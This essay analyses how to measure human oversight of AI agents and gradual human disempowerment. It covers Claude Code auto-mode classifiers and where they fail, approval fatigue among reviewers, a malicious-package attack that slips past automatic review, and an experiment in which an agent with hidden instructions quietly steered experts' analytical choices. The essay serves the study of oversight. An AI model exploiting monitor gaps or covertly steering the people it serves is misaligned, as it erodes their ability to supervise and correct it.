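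Claude judged that 80% of these calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. The published figures don't show how these groups overlap with the 0.8% of calls that were irreversible. About 8,000 calls were irreversible and about 270,000 had no human involved, so anywhere from zero to 8,000 calls could have been both. The number of calls that were both would be a better measure of risk than any of the three percentages.

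The estimate that 73% of calls had a human involved is also uncertain. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a call as having one when it didn't, for example when the agent was only moderating a message a person had written. Anthropic therefore calls its estimate an upper bound. However, some customers may review an agent's work later in systems Anthropic can't see, which would make the true figure higher. Excluding the sample's security tests, which probably run unattended more often than real work, would also raise the estimate. The data cover only one provider's customers.

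Human involvement was lower for harder work, at 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run).

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has fallen somewhat since mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its models could already work more independently than people let them. That may be right, but the 99.9th percentile reflects only a tiny share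 of turns, and a long turn may still be supervised, since the user could be watching.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

### Fading supervision or a change of method

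Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people need to be able to intervene when it matters, but requiring them to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making them safer. Claude also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

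The same data are compatible with supervision fading. An interruption rate per turn can rise while the rate per action falls, because turns get longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a prompt from a novice at the task sets off about five actions and one from an expert about twelve. If new and long-time users differed by as much, 5% of turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions for new users, and 9% would mean 0.75 for experienced ones. (Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, so this is only a rough check.)

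Some interruptions are not supervision. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to go on alone.

The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have auto-approved often even in their first week.

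Between August and December 2025, the number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session with Claude fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People should intervene less when an agent makes fewer mistakes, so the drop alone does not show that supervision got worse. Determining that would require knowing how many of the remaining mistakes people caught, which the study does not report.

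There is good evidence that some users changed how they supervise AI systems, but it comes from programming, where supervising by interruption is easy because programmers can run tests and compare versions before they release anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the change may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

The June 2026 report has newer data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four user prompts, with around ten actions per prompt. The report excludes sessions that run without a user present,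 which make up a substantial share of activity and are likely the least supervised.

### Automatic approval becomes the default

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative on 24 March, and the company opened auto mode to all users on 10 July. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An October update extended the change to most of the company's other Claude apps.

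In Claude Code's auto mode, a person no longer approves each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files needs no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, because users can undo them. A second model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

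The new default replaces manual approval with a classifier, so figures on human involvement from before and after the change are not comparable. Suppose new users run one session each, and 20% of those who start in July switch off manual approval, while 90% of those who start in September keep the new default. The share of sessions without manual approval rises from 20% to 90%, even though the September users only accepted the software's default setting. A count of sessions with a safeguard would not show this change, because the classifier is a safeguard. In the February study, the figures for safeguards and human involvement were close, at 80% and 73%, but they can now differ widely.

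The older figures were also imperfect, since many users had already stopped approving individual actions. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing certain commands in advance. Most of these rules covered whole programming languages, which in practice allows almost any action.

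To keep the series meaningful, providers could report separately the actions that a person approved one by one, those that a person's standing rule allowed, those that a classifier allowed, and those that nothing checked. They could also calculate the old and new figures side by side for a few months.

Other companies have made similar changes. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, now turns on automatic review by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the review classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that a person is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

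OpenAI describes automatic review in its coding agent Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't give the agent access to anything new. That is accurate for permissions, but a measure of human involvement has to record when an automatic reviewer replaces a human. In internal data from March 2026, OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions referred to it, and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that about 8% of actions reached the reviewer.

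### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's main argument for the new default is that manual approval had stopped working. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. That rate alone is weak evidence, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People seem to read the plans but approve individual commands without reading them.

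Approving an agent's plan doesn't determine what the agent will do. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that users who give an agent goals also leave it some choice in how to pursue them, and that a small mistake can spread quickly because agents act across many systems.

To test human reviewers, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

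The testers would have added little to the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so having a person review those commands too would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The study is strong evidence that tired people approve dangerous actions, but weaker evidence about careful people who would suffer from a mistake. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic designed the study and benefits if customers let its agents run for longer.

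The classifier also did worse on actual mistakes, missing 17% (about nine) of 52 cases where Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work.

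In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't keep them safe. He notes that auto mode's classifier misses 11% of the test commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. He gives the example of a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, and says he can't see how any version of auto mode could stop this attack.

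Automatic approval also changes when people can step in. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pull requests in the morning. The agent had run until 5 a.m., and he could review the result but could not interrupt the work.

### How supervision wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that boredom is only part of the problem. An agent produces more plans, commands and output than its user can follow, so the user relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The user also gets out of practice, as Williams and Yampolskiy warned, and loses some of the skill needed to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues trace this idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in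 1983 that the better an automated system becomes, the less prepared its operators are when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. If a company treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains its models on them, the models could learn to write plans that are easy to approve, which would make users even less careful.

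One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. This difference may make adapting harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt, and Anthropic's experienced users do interrupt more.

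The evidence that reviewers get tired is much better than the evidence that they lose skill. The 1,053 testers got worse within a single session, which rest might fix. Mitchell and colleagues support the claim of longer-term skill loss with self-reports, studies of other kinds of automation and early findings on brain activity in people who write essays with AI. Breaks and shorter shifts help against fatigue, but addressing lost skill requires regular work without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend.

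### Testing the people who supervise

Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring supervision by planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses them can take a break, switch tasks or retrain. Anthropic's altered permission request worked the same way.

The catch rate from such tests makes figures on human involvement far more useful:

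share of harmful actions that people stop = share of harmful actions that reach a person × share of those that the person catches

Suppose people review 80% of an agent's actions, with harmful and harmless actions reviewed at the same rate, and catch 15% of the harmful ones they see. They stop 12% of all harmful actions. Now suppose a classifier sends them only 5% of the actions, including 70% of the harmful ones, and they catch half of those because they have fewer actions to review. They then stop 35% of all harmful actions, almost three times as many, even though the share of actions they review has fallen from 80% to 5%.

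The result depends on the classifier sending people the right 5% of cases. If those cases included only 20% of the harmful actions, people would stop 10% of all harmful actions, slightly fewer than before.

Errors planted to test human reviewers must be harmless if approved and about as hard to spot as real ones, since obvious errors would inflate the catch rate. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so the catch rate should be reported with the share of good actions the reviewer wrongly rejects. The catch rate is also imprecise when few errors are planted. If a reviewer catches 10 errors out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, while catching 100 out of 200 narrows the range to about 43% to 57%.

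Everyday records can supplement the tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less as the day goes on, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a reviewer may also speed up with experience or disagree less because the agent has improved.

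Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use in performance reviews. Staff who expect that have a reason to learn to recognize the planted errors, or to leave requests open for a minute so that their review times look respectable. Publishing catch rates for teams rather than individuals would reduce that pressure and provide the larger samples that the tests need.

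## Why a share of actions is not a measure of control

Even a complete count of AI actions, and of the human checks on them, would not show who controls the results. Roughly, a person controls an outcome if it would have been different had they wanted something different. Suppose a shop owner's AI agent places all of her orders, so the AI share of orders is 100%. If she decides to stop selling shoes, the orders for shoes stop. A manager, meanwhile, signs every job offer himself, so the AI share of offers is zero, but software has removed 195 of the 200 applicants before he sees the list. His wishes can only affect which of the remaining five gets the job.

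### When a high share overstates AI control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away, and gives the example of people who use AI to write all of their code. It suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

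Data on programming support this objection. Suppose a Claude Code session has 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, and the user makes 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, as in Anthropic's data. Claude then makes 35 of the 50 decisions, or 70%, although the user made most of the decisions about what to build. If the user could not program before, they have also gained an ability, even though the AI share of their code is 100%.

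The objection that a share of actions does not measure control is weaker for a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's participation, and that this incentive weakens as AI replaces people. Users could each get more done with AI while the economy needs fewer of them. On this argument, a high share of actions taken by AI matters even if every user directs their own agent, because it indicates how little the economy still depends on human work. The share is still a poor guide to who directs the agents today.

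### Other ways to measure power

Among several alternatives to adoption figures, the post lists formal definitions of power, which measure roughly how well someone could achieve many different goals from their present position. The post warns against training an AI agent to maximise such a measure, because the AI could do so by giving someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. If the control has eight unlabelled buttons and only one produces the outcome the person wants, a single press has a one in eight chance of producing it, however impressive the possible outcomes are.

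Another alternative is to test how well people can predict what a system will do. The post compares an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. Prediction is easier to test than power, since researchers could show users twenty situations and ask what their agent would do in each. But people can often predict things they can't change, as passengers can predict where a train will stop.

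A reply to the post uses musical instruments to show that the number of possible outcomes is not enough to measure control. A programmer who manipulates sound waves directly can produce any sound, but a piano, which offers far fewer, is more useful to most people who want to compose. The post also suggests testing whether overseers rubber-stamp AI decisions. According to another reply, such tests would miss failures caused by the institution, for example when a reviewer spots a problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability.

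The easiest alternative is to ask people whether they feel in control, but there is reason to doubt their answers. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, an expert may well notice that a particular suggestion is wrong, but noticing that their whole sense of a problem has shifted is a different mental task.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

An experiment published in October 2026 tested whether experts notice this kind of influence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. To check this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists worked with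 Claude Code and then recommended what should happen to the programme. Because the specialists issued the recommendations, a count of who issued them would put the AI share at zero.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each analyst had to make four decisions on the way to a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. They had to decide whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms, which farms the estimate should cover, and how to weight the data. For each decision and for the final recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to choose the option the agent would favour, and told the agent in hidden instructions. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

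Across four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would be expected if the agent had no influence. The figure ranged from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for how to measure yield, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Because a coin flip determined the agent's side, the agent and the analyst can't have agreed so often just because one option was better.

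The researchers also estimated how much the agent's preference shifted four kinds of choice. The p-value is the probability of seeing a shift at least as large as the one estimated if the agent had no effect.

| Choice | Shift caused by the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen in the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
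| Recommendation at odds with the analyst's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72 points are the same result as the 86%, because if 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the other, the difference is 72 points. The coin flip therefore determined roughly 72% of the analytical decisions, and the rest would have gone the same way whichever option the agent favoured.

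Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that analysts who had already expressed a view changed it in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Mediafax reports that 54% of the analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured this, and 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the p-value of 0.069 comes from a one-sided test, which tests for an effect only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, so the experiment is weak evidence that the agent's preference directly changed the analysts' recommendations.

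The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly. By that stage the analysts had an estimate of the programme's benefit and a threshold to compare it with, but the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. There were few analysts, so this result needs to be replicated in a new sample.

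Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as the others, which suggests that self-report is a poor measure of control. Most analysts accurately remembered what they had decided. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

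TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up autonomy. That is fair, because a good colleague's argument might have had the same effect. But a coin flip decided which side the agent argued, and it would have argued the other side equally well. An analyst who heard only one side had reasons for the choice but did not control what it was.

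The experiment exaggerates what happens in ordinary work because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and it covers only one task and one model. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. However, an effect as large as 72 points is unlikely to depend on such details.

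The agent may also have helped the analysts. Six of the 11 specialists who chose to work without it made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The groups aren't comparable, since those without the agent had less experience on average. Still, the agent could well have made the analysts more competent while taking over their judgement calls, and an action count would show neither effect.

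Shared preferences matter more when many people use the same model. Suppose ten research teams face one of these decisions, the model leans the same way for all of them, and each team has an 86% chance of following it. The chance that all ten choose the model's option is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%, compared with about 0.1% if they chose at random. Ten matching studies would look like independent confirmation, even though one model had influenced them all.

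The researchers suggest that agents present the case for both options, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested an interface of this kind, which showed people the other analyses an agent could have run. Participants rarely thought of specific alternatives on their own, and some felt more in control when shown them. Two thirds preferred the new interface, but it took more mental effort.

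### When people keep their own judgement

Other studies found less deference. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks and write a closing report on each alert. The assistant's text appeared in 91% of these reports, but its verdict appeared in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. Analysts who deleted the recommendation still reused a median of 94.2% of the draft, compared with 97.2% among those who kept the recommendation. Counting AI-written text would therefore hardly distinguish analysts who accepted the assistant's recommendation from those who rejected it.

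The 67% does not measure influence either. The assistant and the analyst may have reached the same verdict because the evidence was clear, and the assistant's verdicts were not assigned at random to rule this out.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a negotiation experiment in which people often changed or ignored AI suggestions, and AI coaching had minimal influence on their final decisions. Participants kept using AI to draft offers but used their own judgement to accept or reject other people's. The paper suggests that this was because yes-or-no decisions are simpler and give faster feedback. Neither of the farm analysts' options was wrong, so they had no such feedback, which may be why they followed the agent so often.

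### Chatbot users who act on what they read

People also act on advice from chatbots that have no tools. *Who's in Charge?*, two of whose four authors work at Anthropic, gives the example of a person who values a forest but has no time to write a public comment about a plan to clear it. An AI drafts a comment that misstates the person's view, and the person submits it. An action count would record one human action and no AI action.

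In the study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself. A sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still go where they want with GPS.

The researchers applied this definition to 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks, one for each part of the definition. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the ratings mostly describe potential rather than actual harm.

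Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in more than one in 10,000. The study also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as users who regretted sending AI-written messages and said "it wasn't me". It found actions that conflicted with the user's values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million.

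According to the study, these estimates of actual harm are likely a lower bound, since people seldom return to a chatbot to report regret. But at such low rates, false alarms could also inflate the estimates. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for the whole 0.018%. The validation doesn't rule out this error rate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

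The differences between topics are probably more reliable. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Agents' recorded actions are concentrated in software, so an action count would be highest in the area where this problem is least common.

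Users also gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This could mean that people like being misled or are content to defer, but in either case satisfaction is a poor measure of control.

### Choosing what people choose from

Agenda control is influence gained by choosing which options reach the person who decides. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives examples including a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each still approves the final decision, but the software has already determined what deserves attention. The article, by technology executive Tony Bader, recommends that firms "map influence, not just accountability" by recording what a system ranked, filtered or set as the default.

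In the example of the manager and the 200 applicants, the software excluded 97.5% of the options. That figure overstates its influence if most of the excluded applicants were unqualified and a human assistant would have removed them too. The firm could test this by putting a few randomly chosen rejected applicants back on the shortlist, unmarked, and recording how often the manager picks one. If he picks them about as often as the applicants the software chose, the software is discarding people he would want.

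Whoever controls the agenda can influence a decision without removing any options. In a standard example from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, three managers choose between suppliers A, B and C by majority vote. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they vote between two suppliers and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. An AI assistant that knows their preferences and sets the order of the votes could therefore pick the winner without casting a vote. If everyone votes honestly, this works only when preferences form a circle like this one, because a supplier that beats both others would win in any order.

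### Groups that can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux treat agenda control as one of three ways AI reduces human agency. The other two are human disenfranchisement, where fewer people hold decision-making roles, and AI enfranchisement, where AI systems gain such roles. They use a group's members and voting rule to list its decisive coalitions, the sets of members able to settle an outcome. A coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves.

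The three measures are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their make-up. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can win a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens when AI systems replace people one at a time.

| AI members | AI share of votes | Trios of people only | Mixed trios | Trios of AI systems only |
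|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose AI systems replace the people on a five-member committee one at a time, and the committee decides by majority vote. With two AI members, every majority includes at least one person. With three, the AI members can settle any matter if they agree, and the people need at least one AI vote to pass anything. Each replacement raises the AI share of votes by 20 points, so the share does not show that the third replacement matters more than the others.

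AI systems can also gain control without gaining seats. Suppose the committee has three people and two AI members, and two of the people leave and are not replaced. A majority is now two votes out of three, so the AI members can decide everything together. They gain this control through human disenfranchisement, which a count of AI seats would not show.

Coalition measures are also incomplete, because they show which groups could win but not which are likely to vote together. Suppose the two AI members of a committee of five run on the same model and always agree, while the three people vote independently, each as likely to vote yes as no. The AI pair loses only if all three people oppose it, so it is on the winning side 87.5% of the time. If all five members voted independently, each would be on the winning side 69% of the time. The table's count of all-AI trios for this committee is zero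 in both cases.

The measures also treat a person's vote as fully human. If the three people had followed their own AI assistants as often as the farm analysts did, much of the judgement would have come from AI, but the makeup of the coalitions would look the same. The table would also be the same if an AI system had written the agenda, unless one counts whoever selects the options as part of the decision.

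Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A small business whose owner decides everything fits this description, so whether such an end state is alarming depends on who or what is in the coalition. How quickly coalitions change also matters, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking them over time. They also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require people who still know how to do the work.

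These measures need information that action logs don't contain: who has authority over what, what rule the group uses to decide, which AI members share a model, and who chose the options. Boards and credit committees usually write down their voting rules, but much of the authority in an ordinary firm is informal. For example, an assistant with no vote may be able to delay a decision until it no longer matters. Moon and Boudreaux also propose a minimum level of human participation, but its usefulness would depend on the quality of this information.

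No published study appears to have applied these coalition measures to a real institution. A bank's credit committee would be a practical place to start, since its minutes record who voted. The bank would also have to record which loan applications its software had rejected before the committee met.

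## How growth in AI control could go unnoticed

Large transfers of control to AI systems may happen without a recorded event, unlike smaller ones such as an AI system joining a bank's credit committee, which would appear in the minutes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden jump in AI abilities and without any AI system seeking power. They think the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. If they are right, people could easily miss the loss as it happens, because each step looks like an improvement to whoever takes it.

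### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, although history includes many exceptions, including genocide. They give two reasons why these systems serve people. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important reason, and easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

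They then argue that both influences weaken if AI systems replace people in enough roles. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy coffee mainly because they are paid for work that others need. If firms replace their staff with AI, less income goes to wages, and producers have less reason to serve people who live on wages. This can happen without any firm intending it, because each firm saves money by replacing staff, and a firm that refuses loses business to rivals that don't.

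Cultural ideas have so far needed human followers to spread. Communities that adopted very destructive ideas tended to lose out to others, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and exchange ideas among themselves, an idea could spread even while it ruins the people who hold it.

A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence that this dependence matters. These states live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes, so they can pay less attention to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample because it earns a great deal from oil and is a stable democracy, though it was one before it found the oil.

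| System | What a handover offers | What the system then needs less | What could still look healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Lower costs than rivals with human staff | Workers, and their wages as a source of spending | Economic growth and household wealth |
| Culture | Cheap personal content and tireless companions | People to create ideas and pass them on | The amount and variety of art |
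| State | Faster administration and an edge over rival countries | Taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Crime rates, public services and regular elections |

The change would be worse if two further premises hold. First, where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively, as when a media company that earns money from viewing time uses AI to make its programmes more addictive. Second, the three systems influence each other. For example, companies that grow rich from automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it and advertise to make it popular.

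Trying to fix one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit calls this pattern a shell game in a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Each fix is reasonable on its own, since states can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but all three systems are losing their reliance on people at the same time.

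### Objections and replies

The economist Tyler Cowen asks in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) when humans were ever in control. He points out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI, and that societies still rarely do so. He expects AI systems to have many owners and to be no better at colluding against people than the rich are now, so he thinks lasting checks and balances are the more likely result.

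Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that the argument doesn't depend on collusion. Suppose a hundred retailers each use their own AI purchasing agent, and waiting for a human buyer's approval delays every order by a day. A retailer that drops the approval restocks sooner, so the others follow. Eventually no human buyer is left, although no two agents ever communicated. This answers Cowen's point about collusion but leaves open whether the retailers lose anything important, since an owner who sets the goals and can change them may not need to approve orders. Mowshowitz thinks competition will eventually take the goals out of owners' hands too, a much stronger claim with little evidence so far.

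In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post he describes as very rough, Tom Davidson argues that power would become concentrated among a few people rather than be lost by all humans. He reasons that even if wages disappear, some people will still own the capital, and AI systems that own nothing will earn nothing. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it heavily. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, since they could ask truthful AI systems to warn them. He guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

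The objection about ownership is a good one, but it relies on a state that protects property and collects taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to come under the same pressure. Even if the objection were right, it would be little comfort to most people, who own little capital. The AI share of decisions could rise in the same way whether a few owners or nobody ended up in charge, so an indicator would also have to record who, if anyone, controls the AI systems.

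Davidson expects that because the change would be slow, people would understand it better as it unfolds and respond more effectively than they could now. But they would have to recognise the problem early enough. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which is very uncertain how likely the scenario is, points out that the first people to hand decisions to AI do well. For example, a trading firm makes more money, or a politician with an AI adviser wins an election. Davidson also describes a version of the scenario, which he finds more convincing than he expected, in which people come to prefer AI systems that play down long-term risks.

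The sociological objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios leave out feedback that would slow the trend. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 and the American screenwriters who struck over AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths. This weakens the prediction of one smooth worldwide decline in human control. However, Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Workers also usually strike over losses they can see, such as jobs. Different national paths might make the change easier to detect, since other countries could compare themselves with one that keeps people in its decisions.

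Some critics accept that people may hand over most decisions to AI but deny that this would be bad. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to rely on AI that is more competent and better motivated than people. That is a reasonable position, but people can't choose it deliberately unless they know how much they have already handed over.

### Steps too small to notice

Suppose the share of decisions made by AI in a benefits office starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a month. After five years it is 70%. A manager who compares each month with the one before sees nothing unusual. As Moon and Boudreaux put it, the danger is that no single change appears catastrophic.

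Sampling error makes the problem worse. If the office checks 1,000 decisions a month and the AI share is around 30%, the difference between two months has a standard error of about 2 points, so a one-point monthly rise can't be distinguished from chance. Over twelve months, the rise adds up to 12 points, more than five times the standard error. Someone who looks only at the latest monthly change will therefore miss a trend that is clear when each month is compared with a fixed starting date, provided the definitions haven't changed since then.

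Indicators may miss the earliest steps. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people may compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI agents that work alone. If those teams win on cost, their work could drift away from what people value while a person still delivers it. Suppose a lawyer writes contracts one year, edits AI drafts the next, and only signs them the year after. A count of who issued the contracts would give a human share of 100% in all three years.

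Governments also have limited attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which governments keep turning to emergency relief for visibly collapsing industries, while people's role in the economy slowly shrinks and nobody deals with it. This scenario is imagined and isn't evidence, but a slow trend would plausibly get less of a minister's time than an urgent crisis.

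### Averages that stay the same

The average share of decisions made by AI can stay the same while a few places lose human decision-making entirely. Suppose ten benefits offices handle equal numbers of cases, and AI decides 30% of the cases in each. A year later, AI decides every case in three of the offices and none in the other seven. The average is still 30%. Publishing the highest share at any one office, or the number of offices above 90%, would show the change.

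Tracking only the median can miss growth in the extremes. In Anthropic's data, the median length of a Claude Code turn barely changed over time, while the longest one in a thousand turns became nearly twice as long.

### A falling share and a rising count

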